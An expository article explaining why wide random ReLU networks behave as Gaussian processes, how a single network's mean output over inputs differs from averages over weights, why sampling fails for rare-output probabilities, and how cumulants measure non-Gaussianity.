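# Wide random neural networks as Gaussian processes, and the higher-order cumulants needed to estimate rare outputs

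## Random networks and the two averages one can take over them

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through many rounds of simple arithmetic. Its adjustable numbers, called weights, start out random, and training changes them step by step until the outputs become useful. Theorists have studied the random starting state closely, partly because every trained network begins there and partly because randomness allows calculations that nobody can do for a trained network. The best-known result is that a very wide random network behaves almost like a Gaussian process, which is completely described by its mean and covariance. The small departures from Gaussian behavior hardly change typical outputs, but they can dominate the probability of a rare one.

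### The multilayer perceptron

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) alternates two operations: multiplication by a weight matrix, and a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$ applied to each coordinate separately. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, work from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group in AI safety, write it as

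$$M_\theta(x) = W^{(L+1)}\,\phi\big(W^{(L)} \cdots \phi\big(W^{(2)}\,\phi\big(W^{(1)}x\big)\big)\cdots\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. Each $W^{(\ell)}$ is an $n \times n$ matrix, so the input, the output and every layer in between consist of $n$ numbers. The width is $n$, and the depth is $L$, the number of hidden layers. Each of the $n$ positions in a layer is a neuron. Neuron $i$ in layer $\ell$ has a pre-activation, the weighted sum $z_i^{(\ell)} = \sum_j W_{ij}^{(\ell)} x_j^{(\ell-1)}$, and an activation, $x_i^{(\ell)} = \phi(z_i^{(\ell)})$. The input is $x^{(0)}$, and the output is one last weighted sum with no $\phi$ after it. Many networks also add a constant, a bias, to each weighted sum; the definition above has none.

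The usual choice of $\phi$ is ReLU, the function $\max(z, 0)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a nonlinear function, the whole network would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication.

### Means, variances and Gaussians

The mean of a random quantity, written $\mathbb{E}[\cdot]$, is its long-run average. The variance is the mean squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, gives the typical size of a fluctuation. The covariance of two quantities is the mean of the product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when the two tend to be high together and zero when they are independent, though zero covariance does not in general guarantee independence.

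A Gaussian distribution is a bell curve with density proportional to $\exp(-(z-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2)$. Its mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ fix the entire curve, including the far tails. A standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1, exceeds 3 with probability about 0.00135 and exceeds 5 with probability about 3 in 10 million. Several quantities are jointly Gaussian when every weighted sum of them is Gaussian. Their means and covariances then determine their joint distribution, and zero covariance implies independence. A standard Gaussian input, written $\mathcal{N}(0, I_n)$, has $n$ independent coordinates, each a standard Gaussian.

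### Why the weights have variance 2/n

To initialize a ReLU network, one typically draws every weight independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $2/n$. The number comes from He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, and the argument is short. A pre-activation is a sum of $n$ products $w_j x_j$. The weights are independent with mean zero, so the cross terms vanish and

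$$\mathbb{E}[z^2] = n \cdot \mathrm{Var}(w) \cdot \mathbb{E}[x^2].$$

Each $x$ is the ReLU of a pre-activation from the layer before. This pre-activation is symmetric around zero, so ReLU halves its mean square. Each layer therefore multiplies the pre-activation mean square by $\tfrac{1}{2}\, n\, \mathrm{Var}(w)$, which equals 1 when $\mathrm{Var}(w) = 2/n$.

An error in the variance compounds with depth. With variance $1/n$, which would be right for a network without ReLU, the mean square halves at every layer, so after 30 layers the standard deviation has shrunk by a factor of about 33,000. He and colleagues saw this effect in image classifiers. At 22 layers, networks trained with either scale, but at 30 layers the network with the older scale stalled completely while the one with the new scale learned. Their derivation was heuristic, and *A Fully Rigorous Proof of the Derivation of Xavier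 and He's Initialization* (Nguyen, 2021) later supplied a proof. For other activation functions $\phi$, the same reasoning gives variance $1/(n\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(Z)^2])$, where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian. For ReLU, that expectation is one half.

No ReLU comes before the first layer, so using a weight variance of $2/n$ there as well turns inputs of variance 1 into pre-activations of variance 2. The pre-activation variance then stays at 2 in every later layer.

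### Averaging over weights and averaging over inputs

A variance of 2 is ambiguous unless we say whether it is taken over the weights or the inputs, since both are random. Averaging over the weights fixes the input and redraws the network, so it describes a population of networks. Averaging over the inputs fixes the network and redraws the input, so it describes how that one network behaves.

Physicists call the average over weights annealed and the average over inputs quenched. The terms come from work on spin glasses, which are magnets with disorder frozen into them. *Non-equilibrium physics* (2023) explains that the annealed average applies when the disorder changes much faster than the experiment runs, so that it averages out like any other fluctuation. The quenched average applies when the disorder barely changes during the experiment and only the spins fluctuate. In a neural network,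 the weights correspond to the disorder and the inputs to the spins.

A network of width 2 is enough to see the two averages disagree. Suppose the first-layer pre-activations are $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and consider a second-layer neuron with weights 0.9 and 0.4:

$$z = 0.9\,\max(x_1 + x_2,\, 0) + 0.4\,\max(x_1 - x_2,\, 0).$$

This is never negative and sometimes positive, so its mean over inputs is positive. Over inputs, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2. The ReLU of a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$ has mean $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which is 0.564 here, so the neuron's mean over inputs is $(0.9 + 0.4) \times 0.564 \approx 0.73$. If we instead fix the input and redraw the weights, the pair $(-0.9, -0.4)$ is as likely as $(0.9, 0.4)$. Every value of $z$ is therefore matched by an equally likely $-z$, so the mean over weights is zero for every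 input.

The discrepancy persists in wide networks. All the first-layer activations in a wide network have a mean over inputs close to 0.564, so a second-layer neuron's mean over inputs is roughly 0.564 times the sum of its $n$ incoming weights. That sum has variance 2 however large $n$ is. Each neuron's mean is therefore fixed once the weights are drawn, but it varies between neurons and between networks, with a typical size of 0.8.

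Luther and Seung (2019), in *Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks*, turned this into a decomposition of the total variance:

$$2 = \underbrace{(\text{mean over inputs})^2}_{\text{averaged over networks}} + \underbrace{\text{variance over inputs}}_{\text{averaged over networks}}.$$

At the second layer of pre-activations the split is about 0.64 + 1.36. Iterating Luther and Seung's infinite-width formula gives a nearly even split at the third layer and about 1.36 + 0.64 at the fifth, which is the output of a network with four hidden layers. The drift continues slowly until almost all of the variance is between networks, because ReLU raises the mean of its input and lowers the variance, while multiplying by a random matrix leaves the ratio of the two unchanged on average. In simulations of 50-layer networks with widths from 30 to 3,000, Luther and Seung found that the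 drift was weaker in narrow networks and approached the formula as the width grew.

The square of a neuron's mean over inputs equals the average of $z(a)\,z(b)$ over two independently drawn inputs $a$ and $b$. Averaging that over weights as well gives the covariance, across networks, between the neuron's values at two unrelated inputs. So if unrelated inputs give correlated outputs over weights, individual networks must have non-zero means over inputs, and vice versa. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) took all expectations over weights and found that this correlation decays to zero with depth exactly when $\phi$ is nonlinear and has mean zero under a standard Gaussian. ReLU fails this condition because its mean is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, but tanh and ReLU with that constant subtracted both satisfy it. In a tanh network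 without biases, the mean over inputs is exactly zero by symmetry, so Wu and colleagues had to add biases to make estimating it a nontrivial problem.

Biases can also make the two averages disagree again. Jonasson (2026), in *Annealed correlation and quenched noise sensitivity in biased deep neural networks*, studied networks with random biases in which $\phi$ is the sign of $z$, and compared the output (plus or minus one) at an input and at a slightly altered copy. For a fixed network, under mild conditions on the depth and the alteration, the covariance of the two outputs over inputs tends to zero as the width grows, even when the copy differs in only two coordinates. Over weights and inputs together, the covariance stays positive. When the biases are as strong as the weighted sums, Jonasson's formula gives a covariance of about 0.58, all of which comes from differences between the networks'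 mean outputs. Nearly every one of these networks is sensitive to small changes in the input, although the combined average alone would suggest that they are stable.

Most of the theory of wide networks, including the Gaussian process limit, concerns the average over weights. Describing how a particular network behaves requires the average over inputs.

### The estimation problem

Wu and colleagues pose the question as follows. An algorithm receives the weights $\theta$ of one network and has to estimate

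$$\mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_n)}\big[M_\theta(X)\big],$$

the expected output over standard Gaussian inputs. They do average over weights in the end, but only to score the algorithm: they compute its squared error on each network first and then average those errors over random networks.

With one hidden layer, the mean of output $i$ is exactly $\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\sum_j W^{(2)}_{ij} s_j$, where $s_j$ is the length of the $j$-th row of $W^{(1)}$. In the second hidden layer, each pre-activation is a sum of many rectified Gaussians, all computed from the same input, and its distribution over inputs is only approximately Gaussian. The simple formula for the mean of a ReLU therefore no longer applies, and the exact answer is an integral over $n$ dimensions that is typically intractable. ARC opened a public contest on this problem in 2026, beginning with width 256 and eight hidden layers.

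If we replace the final ReLU with a threshold function, equal to 1 when $z > 3$ and 0 otherwise, the expected output over inputs becomes the probability that the pre-activation $z$ exceeds 3. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the general task low probability estimation. Given a model, a precisely specified input distribution and a yes-or-no property of the output, the task is to estimate how often the property holds, even when it holds too rarely for random sampling to find it.

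### Monte Carlo sampling

The standard method for any of these problems is Monte Carlo sampling. It draws $N$ random inputs, runs the network on each, and averages the results. The estimate is correct on average, and its mean squared error is the variance of a single forward pass divided by $N$. Wu and colleagues therefore report mean squared error in units of that variance, and this variance-normalized error is exactly $1/N$ for sampling. Reducing the root-mean-square error tenfold requires a hundred times as many samples.

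The average over weights helps little with this problem. It is zero, so using it means guessing zero for every network. By the infinite-width split above, that guess has a variance-normalized error of about 1.36/0.64, or 2.1, for a network with four hidden layers, compared with 1 for one forward pass on one random input.

Sampling is hard to beat because the $1/N$ factor does not depend on the number of input dimensions or on how complicated the network is. A forward pass takes on the order of $n^2$ operations per layer, so at fixed depth, reaching an error of $\varepsilon^2$ takes on the order of $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ operations. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the inputs more evenly than chance would, improved on this by a factor of only about 1 to 10 in Wu and colleagues' tests at width 256.

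For rare events the same $1/N$ is much less comforting. Suppose the event has probability $p$. Each sample contributes a 1 or a 0, with variance $p(1-p)$, so the squared error of the estimate is $p(1-p)/N$. That looks tiny, but an error of 0.0001 is useless if $p$ is one in a million. What matters is the error relative to $p$, which *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) gives as

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}.$$

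Getting within about 10% of a one-in-a-million probability therefore takes around 100 million samples.

With far fewer samples than $1/p$, the estimate is nearly always zero. Wu and colleagues' rare-event comparison used $N = 5{,}695$ samples. If $p = 10^{-6}$, the chance of seeing no event in that many samples is above 99.4%, and in the remaining cases the estimate is at least 1/5,695, which is more than 170 times too high. The root-mean-square relative error is about 1,300%, compared with 100% for an estimator that always outputs zero. According to the formula, the two errors are equal almost exactly at $p = 1/N$, and in the experiments too, sampling did worse than guessing zero below that point. Seeing no events suggests that $p$ is probably not much larger than $1/N$, but gives almost no information about how much smaller it is. Wu and Hilton point out that sampling cannot distinguish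 $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$.

The same problem arises when checking any better method. Wu and Hilton tested estimators on small language models for probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, allowing each method 65,536 runs of the model, and used about 4 billion random samples to estimate the true values. At a probability of $10^{-9}$, 4 billion samples produce only about four hits, so the reference value is uncertain by roughly half. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, worked in the same range and also treated plain sampling as infeasible.

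When plain sampling fails, importance sampling can sometimes work. It draws inputs from a distribution that produces the event more often, then reweights the results to correct for the change. It beat plain sampling in Wu and Hilton's language models, but it depends on finding inputs that cause the event. When that search fails, the estimate is zero again.

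## Why an infinitely wide random network is a Gaussian process

The calculation behind the $2/n$ rule dealt only with variances, but for a wide network we can describe the whole distribution. If we fix an input and redraw the weights, a neuron's value follows a bell curve, and its values at several fixed inputs are jointly Gaussian. A random function with this property for every finite set of inputs is called a Gaussian process, and the function $K(a,b)$ that gives the covariance of its values at inputs $a$ and $b$ is its kernel. The randomness comes entirely from the weights, not from the inputs (Bahri, Hanin and colleagues, 2023, *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*).

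### One hidden layer

A first-layer pre-activation $z_i^{(1)}(a) = \sum_j W^{(1)}_{ij} a_j$ is a sum of Gaussian weights multiplied by fixed numbers, so it is exactly Gaussian at any width. Its covariance at two inputs is $\tfrac{2}{n}\, a \cdot b$. In the second layer,

$$z_i^{(2)}(a) = \sum_{j=1}^n W^{(2)}_{ij}\,\phi\big(z_j^{(1)}(a)\big).$$

Term $j$ involves one second-layer weight and the weights coming into first-layer neuron $j$. No other term involves these weights, so the $n$ terms are independent. They also share the same distribution, with mean zero and variance proportional to $1/n$. By the central limit theorem, their sum is therefore approximately Gaussian when $n$ is large.

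The same reasoning applies to several inputs at once. For inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$, neuron $j$ contributes a triple of numbers. The $n$ triples are independent, so by the multivariate central limit theorem their sum becomes jointly Gaussian as $n$ grows. The same holds for any finite set of inputs, which is the definition of a Gaussian process. Radford Neal published this result for networks with one hidden layer in 1996.

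Two neurons in the second layer have separate incoming weights, so they are uncorrelated. But at finite width they are not independent, because both are sums over the same $n$ activations. If those activations are large in one network, both neurons tend to be far from zero. Hanin (2021) points out in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* that Neal missed this dependence in his thesis. The neurons become independent only in the infinite-width limit, and most of the work in extending the theorem to deep networks is in handling the dependence at finite width.

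### Deeper networks

A third-layer pre-activation sums over second-layer neurons, which are dependent, so the ordinary central limit theorem does not apply. Even if the neurons are uncorrelated and each is exactly Gaussian, their sum may not be Gaussian. *Gaussian Pre-Activations in Neural Networks* (2022) gives a counterexample, which is easiest to see without a nonlinear function. Let $X$ be a standard Gaussian, and let two neurons each equal $X$ times its own independent random sign. Each neuron is a standard Gaussian and their correlation is zero, but their sum is zero half of the time.

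Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, avoided the problem by taking the widths to infinity one layer at a time. Once the first hidden layer is infinitely wide, the neurons in the next layer are independent Gaussian processes, so Neal's argument applies again. Repeating this step gives the result at any fixed depth. But real networks have layers of comparable width, and the outcome could depend on how quickly each layer approaches its limit. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, ruled this out by proving the result for layers that all grow together, even at different rates.

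With Gaussian weights, there is a neat way to see why the limit holds. Freeze every weight up to and including layer $\ell$, and leave the next weight matrix random. Each pre-activation in layer $\ell+1$ is then a sum of Gaussian weights times frozen activations. It is exactly Gaussian, without any appeal to the central limit theorem, and the neurons in the layer are exactly independent of one another. Their common covariance at inputs $a$ and $b$ is

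$$\widehat{K}(a,b) = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n x_j^{(\ell)}(a)\,x_j^{(\ell)}(b).$$

When the earlier weights are no longer held fixed, the only change for layer $\ell+1$ is that $\widehat K$ becomes random. *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks* (2025) starts from the same observation. At finite width, a layer's distribution is a mixture of Gaussians with different covariances, and it differs from a Gaussian only because of this mixing.

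Since $\widehat K$ is an average over $n$ neurons, the law of large numbers suggests that it should converge to its expected value as $n$ grows. Once it does, the mixture becomes a single Gaussian and the neurons become independent. The convergence needs proof because the neurons in the average are slightly dependent. Most of Hanin's proof is an induction over layers showing that this dependence is too weak to matter. The fluctuations in $\widehat K$ shrink like $1/\sqrt n$.

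Hanin also dropped the assumption of Gaussian weights, allowing any distribution with mean zero, the right variance and finite higher moments, since the central limit theorem restores the Gaussian in each layer. But a non-Gaussian bias of fixed size leaves a neuron non-Gaussian even at infinite width, because each neuron has only one bias and nothing averages it out. Matthews and colleagues require the activation function to satisfy $|\phi(u)| \le c + m|u|$ for some constants $c$ and $m$, as ReLU and tanh do. Without some such restriction, the theorem can fail, because some $\phi$ turn a Gaussian into a variable so heavy-tailed that it has no mean.

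The result extends beyond MLPs. Bahri and colleagues describe versions for convolutional and attention layers, and *Gaussian equivalence for CNN with non-Gaussian weights* (2026) uses the same layer-by-layer conditioning for convolutional networks.

Matthews and colleagues also tested how wide a network must be for the Gaussian process to approximate it well. They passed 10 inputs through 2,000 random ReLU networks and compared the outputs with draws from the corresponding Gaussian process. The statistical distance between the two fell as the networks got wider and rose as they got deeper. Separately, they fitted small datasets with Bayesian networks, which average over all settings of the weights plausible given the data. Networks with three hidden layers of only 50 neurons gave predictions close to those of the Gaussian process on five of six datasets. On the sixth, which concerned the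 drag of yacht hulls, the finite networks predicted better. Both tests measured typical values, so they provide little evidence about the far tails.

### The kernel recursion

The limiting process has mean zero, because the weights do. To find its kernel, write out the covariance of a neuron's values at two inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{(\ell+1)}(a)\,z_i^{(\ell+1)}(b)\big] = \sum_{j,k} \mathbb{E}\big[W_{ij}W_{ik}\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[x_j^{(\ell)}(a)\,x_k^{(\ell)}(b)\big].$$

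As in the variance calculation, only the $n$ terms with $j=k$ survive, and each of them carries a factor $2/n$. All the neurons in a layer have the same distribution. The sum is therefore twice the expectation for a single neuron, whose pre-activations at $a$ and $b$ are jointly Gaussian in the limit:

$$K^{(\ell+1)}(a,b) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u)\,\phi(v)\big], \qquad (u,v)\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\begin{pmatrix}K^{(\ell)}(a,a) & K^{(\ell)}(a,b)\\ K^{(\ell)}(a,b) & K^{(\ell)}(b,b)\end{pmatrix}\right).$$

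The recursion starts from $K^{(1)}(a,b) = \tfrac{2}{n}\,a\cdot b$. For each pair of inputs, it passes only three numbers from one layer to the next, and it does not use the weights of any particular network.

For ReLU the expectation has a closed form, which Cho and Saul found in 2009. According to Matthews and colleagues, they reached the right recursion for deep networks through a faulty argument. ReLU commutes with multiplication by a positive number, so the variances factor out. With weight variance $2/n$ they stay constant from layer to layer, and only the correlation $r$ between the values at the two inputs changes:

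$$r' = \frac{1}{\pi}\Big(\sqrt{1-r^2} + r\,(\pi - \arccos r)\Big).$$

Two independent standard Gaussian inputs with many coordinates are nearly perpendicular, so their first-layer correlation is close to 0. Applying the map repeatedly gives correlations of about 0.32 at the second layer, 0.49 at the third, 0.60 at the fourth and 0.68 at the fifth. Doubling these gives covariances of 0.64 at the second layer and 1.36 at the fifth, which are the between-network variances from Luther and Seung's formula above.

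The correlation approaches 1 slowly. The map has slope exactly 1 at $r=1$, and expanding it there shows that the gap $1-r$ eventually shrinks like the inverse square of the depth. Bahri and colleagues use this slope to classify initializations. Different inputs become indistinguishable exponentially fast when the slope is below 1, while even nearly identical inputs drift apart when it is above 1. ReLU with variance $2/n$ is on the border between these cases, which is one reason that deep networks initialized this way can be trained.

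### When different inputs give nearly independent outputs

The climb towards 1 comes from using ReLU. Dunbar and Aaronson's condition for decay to zero, that $\phi$ is nonlinear and has mean zero, has a short proof using Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under the Gaussian distribution. The first few are $\mathrm{He}_0 = 1$, $\mathrm{He}_1 = z$, $\mathrm{He}_2 = z^2-1$ and $\mathrm{He}_3 = z^3-3z$. Any activation function with a finite mean square under a standard Gaussian has an expansion $\phi(z) = \sum_k a_k \mathrm{He}_k(z)$, where the $a_k$ are its Hermite coefficients. If $u$ and $v$ are standard Gaussians with correlation $r$, then $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{He}_j(u)\,\mathrm{He}_k(v)]$ equals $k!\,r^k$ when $j=k$ and zero otherwise.

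Scale the inputs and weights so that every pre-activation has variance 1. Substituting the expansion into the kernel recursion turns the correlation map into a power series:

$$\mathcal{C}(r) = \frac{\sum_k a_k^2\,k!\,r^k}{\sum_k a_k^2\,k!}.$$

The coefficients of this series are non-negative and sum to 1, so $\mathcal{C}(1)=1$ and $\mathcal{C}$ is convex between 0 and 1. At zero, $\mathcal{C}(0)=a_0^2/\mathbb{E}[\phi(Z)^2]$, where $a_0$ is the mean of $\phi$ under a standard Gaussian.

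Suppose that mean is zero and $\phi$ is not a multiple of $z$. The curve runs from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ and lies below the diagonal in between, so every layer reduces a correlation between 0 and 1. A negative correlation shrinks in size too, since $|\mathcal{C}(r)| \le \mathcal{C}(|r|)$. Close to zero, each layer multiplies the correlation by about $a_1^2/\mathbb{E}[\phi(Z)^2]$, which is less than 1, so the decay is exponential. If the mean is not zero, $\mathcal{C}(0)$ is positive, and Dunbar and Aaronson prove that the correlation converges to a positive value. If $\phi$ is linear, $\mathcal{C}(r)=r$ and the correlation does not change with depth.

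For ReLU, $\mathcal{C}(0) = \tfrac{1}{2\pi} \big/ \tfrac12 = 1/\pi$, the 0.32 found above. Subtracting the constant $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ from ReLU removes the $a_0$ term, and the behavior reverses. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, has a positive mean as well and so behaves like plain ReLU. Iterating the maps gives:

| Layer | ReLU, starting at 0 | ReLU, starting at 0.5 | Shifted ReLU, starting at 0.5 |
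|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.29 |

A deep network with shifted ReLU or tanh therefore looks like a random lookup table, in that knowing its output at one input gives almost no information about its output at another. This requires that no input in the set be a multiple of another, since a tanh network without biases always gives opposite outputs at $a$ and $-a$. The theorem also uses an expansion in $1/n$ with the higher-order terms dropped. Dunbar and Aaronson estimate that the width usually has to grow exponentially with the depth for those terms to be as small as the decayed correlations.

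### One fixed network with random inputs

So far the inputs have been fixed and the weights random. The estimation problem reverses this.

The first layer is again exactly Gaussian, for a different reason. The vector $z^{(1)} = W^{(1)}X$ is now a fixed matrix applied to a Gaussian vector, and its covariance matrix is $W^{(1)}W^{(1)\top}$. This matrix describes how different neurons vary together as the input changes, whereas the kernel describes how one neuron's values at different inputs vary together as the weights change. Its diagonal entries are close to 2. An off-diagonal entry is the dot product of two independent rows of weights, with a typical size of $2/\sqrt n$, or 0.125 at width 256.

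After ReLU the activations are no longer Gaussian. Call their mean vector $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The next weight matrix $W$ produces pre-activations with mean $W\mu$ and covariance

$$W\,\Sigma\,W^\top,$$

and both formulas are exact whatever the distribution of the activations. (Getting $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ past the nonlinear function is the harder part.) Each new pre-activation is a weighted sum of $n$ rectified variables that are only weakly dependent, so for most draws of the weights it is close to Gaussian. It is not exactly Gaussian. The width-2 example in the previous section was an extreme case, a neuron that never went negative.

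*Initial Guessing Bias* (Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi, 2023) proves that, in this setting, the distribution of an output neuron over Gaussian inputs converges to a Gaussian as the width grows. Its variance converges to the same value for every neuron and network. Its mean varies from neuron to neuron and follows a Gaussian centered at zero.

One can get the same picture from the ordinary Gaussian process limit. Draw one network and $m$ independent inputs. The limit theorem makes the $m$ outputs jointly Gaussian, each with variance 2 and each pair with covariance $2r$, where $r$ comes from the correlation map. Numbers with these covariances behave exactly like

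$$M + e_1,\quad M + e_2,\quad \ldots,\quad M + e_m,$$

where $M$ has variance $2r$, each $e_i$ has variance $2(1-r)$, and all of them are independent Gaussians with mean zero. Averaging over many inputs removes the $e_i$ and leaves $M$, which must therefore be the network's own mean output.

Hanin's theorem keeps the number of input coordinates fixed while the hidden layers grow, but here the input also has $n$ coordinates, so it grows with them. This makes little difference with Gaussian weights, because the first layer is exactly Gaussian for any number of coordinates, and the inputs enter the kernel only through averages such as $a\cdot a/n$ and $a\cdot b/n$, which converge to 1 and 0.

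Francazi and colleagues studied how a random center affects a classifier. Suppose an untrained network assigns each input to whichever of two output neurons is larger. If the neurons' centers are far apart compared with how much their outputs vary across inputs, nearly every input goes to the same class. A calculation from the limiting Gaussians shows that roughly 38% of networks with four hidden layers put more than nine tenths of inputs in one class, even though the average over networks is an even split. Francazi and colleagues saw the same effect with photographs of cats and dogs. Untrained convolutional networks with ReLU and max pooling usually gave nearly all the pictures one label, while networks with tanh and average pooling usually divided them about evenly.

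A follow-up paper, *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues, 2025), studied batch normalization, which subtracts each neuron's mean over a batch of inputs and rescales the result. Placing it after the ReLU brought the split back to around one half. Batch normalization does this by measuring the centers on actual inputs, information the kernel doesn't contain.

### Why the kernel does not give a network's mean output

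For a single wide network, the limit theorem gives the approximate shape of the distribution over inputs and, through the kernel, its variance. For the mean, it gives only a probability distribution, $M \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 2r)$. The mean of a particular network cannot be computed from the kernel, because the kernel is the same for every network of a given width and depth.

The limit also doesn't describe how the neurons in one network vary together. They are independent given the network at infinite width, but at finite width their covariances are typically of order $1/\sqrt n$, with signs determined by the network's weights. An algorithm that estimates one network's mean therefore has to use those weights.

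Not knowing the center is much worse for rare events. Wu and colleagues' rare-event test, for example, uses the probability that a fourth-layer pre-activation exceeds 3. At infinite width, $M$ has a standard deviation of about 1.10, and the spread over inputs is about 0.89. A network with $M=0$ exceeds the threshold on about 0.04% of inputs. This rises to 1.6% if $M$ is one standard deviation above zero and falls to about 2 in a million if $M$ is one standard deviation below. These last two networks are equally likely and have the same kernel, but their probabilities of exceeding the threshold differ by a factor of about 8,000. The average over all networks is 1.7%, more than 40 times the probability for the network with $M=0$, because a minority of networks with high centers contribute most of it.

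## Cumulants as a measure of departure from a Gaussian

The mean and variance of a nearly Gaussian neuron do not measure how far its distribution is from a Gaussian. Higher moments, the averages $m_k = \mathbb{E}[X^k]$, reflect this departure, but they are large even for a standard Gaussian, which has $m_4 = 3$, $m_6 = 15$ and $m_8 = 105$. If a neuron with mean 0 and variance 1 has a fourth moment of 3.01, only 0.01 of that comes from the departure. Cumulants are combinations of moments that subtract the part predictable from lower-order moments, so a Gaussian's cumulants above the second order are all zero.

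### The partition formula

A partition of a set is a way of splitting it into non-empty blocks. Wu and colleagues define the joint cumulants $\kappa[X_1,\ldots,X_k]$ through the formula

$$\mathbb{E}[X_1\cdots X_k] = \sum_{\pi}\;\prod_{S\in\pi}\kappa[X_s : s\in S],$$

where $\pi$ runs over all partitions of $\{1,\ldots,k\}$. The partition with a single block contributes $\kappa[X_1,\ldots,X_k]$ itself, and every other term involves only lower orders. One can therefore solve for the cumulants one order at a time. The first three orders are

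$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[X_1] &= \kappa[X_1],\\
\mathbb{E}[X_1X_2] &= \kappa[X_1,X_2]+\kappa[X_1]\,\kappa[X_2],\\
\mathbb{E}[X_1X_2X_3] &= \kappa[X_1,X_2,X_3]+\kappa[X_1]\,\kappa[X_2,X_3]+\kappa[X_2]\,\kappa[X_1,X_3]\\
&\quad+\kappa[X_3]\,\kappa[X_1,X_2]+\kappa[X_1]\,\kappa[X_2]\,\kappa[X_3].
\end{aligned}$$

The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the covariance. At order four there are 15 partitions, but when all the means are zero, any partition with a block of size one drops out and only four terms remain:

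$$\mathbb{E}[X_1X_2X_3X_4] = \kappa[X_1,X_2,X_3,X_4] + \kappa[X_1,X_2]\,\kappa[X_3,X_4] + \kappa[X_1,X_3]\,\kappa[X_2,X_4] + \kappa[X_1,X_4]\,\kappa[X_2,X_3].$$

For a single variable, put the same $X$ in every slot and write $\kappa_k$ for the result. Solving for the cumulants gives the formulas in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Semi-invariant*, an older name for a cumulant:

$$\begin{aligned}
\kappa_1 &= m_1, \qquad \kappa_2 = m_2 - m_1^2, \qquad \kappa_3 = m_3 - 3m_1m_2 + 2m_1^3,\\
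\kappa_4 &= m_4 - 4m_1m_3 - 3m_2^2 + 12m_1^2m_2 - 6m_1^4.
\end{aligned}$$

For a standard Gaussian the last line gives $3 - 3 = 0$. To check every order at once, use the cumulant generating function, the logarithm of the average of $e^{tX}$:

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tX}\big] = \kappa_1 t + \kappa_2\frac{t^2}{2!} + \kappa_3\frac{t^3}{3!} + \cdots$$

For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, $\log\mathbb{E}[e^{tX}]$ is exactly $\mu t + \sigma^2t^2/2$, so all cumulants after the second are zero. The joint cumulant of several variables $X_1,\ldots,X_k$ is the coefficient of $t_1t_2\cdots t_k$ in $\log\mathbb{E}[e^{t_1X_1+\cdots+t_kX_k}]$. If these averages are infinite, we can replace $t$ with $it$, since the average of $e^{itX}$ always exists. Hanin (2023) defines cumulants this way in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* and uses them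 to measure how far a finite network is from its Gaussian limit.

Apart from a constant, the Gaussian is the only distribution with finitely many nonzero cumulants, as Sellentin, Jaffe and Heavens (2017) point out in *On the use of the Edgeworth expansion in cosmology I*. So when a method keeps cumulants up to order three or four and sets the rest to zero, no distribution has those cumulants. According to *A Study of High-Order Non-Gaussianity with Applications to Massive Clusters and Large Voids* (2010), a density with third- and fourth-order cumulants but no higher ones would have to be negative somewhere. A truncated list of cumulants can still be a good approximation.

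### Sums and matrix multiplication

Cumulants are linear in each slot:

$$\kappa[aX+bY,\,Z,\ldots] = a\,\kappa[X,Z,\ldots] + b\,\kappa[Y,Z,\ldots].$$

The proof is by induction on the order, starting from the mean, which is linear. The moment on the left of the partition formula is linear in $X_1$, and $X_1$ appears in exactly one block of every partition. If all the lower-order cumulants are linear in $X_1$, then every term on the right except the top cumulant is linear, so the top cumulant is linear as well.

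This property, multilinearity, is all we need to get cumulants through a matrix multiplication. If $z = Wx$, then

$$\kappa[z_i,z_j,z_k] = \sum_{a,b,c} W_{ia}W_{jb}W_{kc}\;\kappa[x_a,x_b,x_c],$$

with one copy of $W$ for each slot. The formula is exact whatever the distribution of the activations, and at order two it reduces to the $W\Sigma W^\top$ of the previous section. The nonlinear function is where approximation comes in.

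Now suppose that $X$ and $Y$ are independent. The average of $e^{sX+tY}$ is then a product, and its logarithm is a function of $s$ plus a function of $t$. No term contains both, so every joint cumulant that includes both $X$ and $Y$ is zero. If we expand $\kappa[X+Y,\ldots,X+Y]$ by linearity, only the all-$X$ and all-$Y$ terms survive:

$$\kappa_k(X+Y) = \kappa_k(X)+\kappa_k(Y).$$

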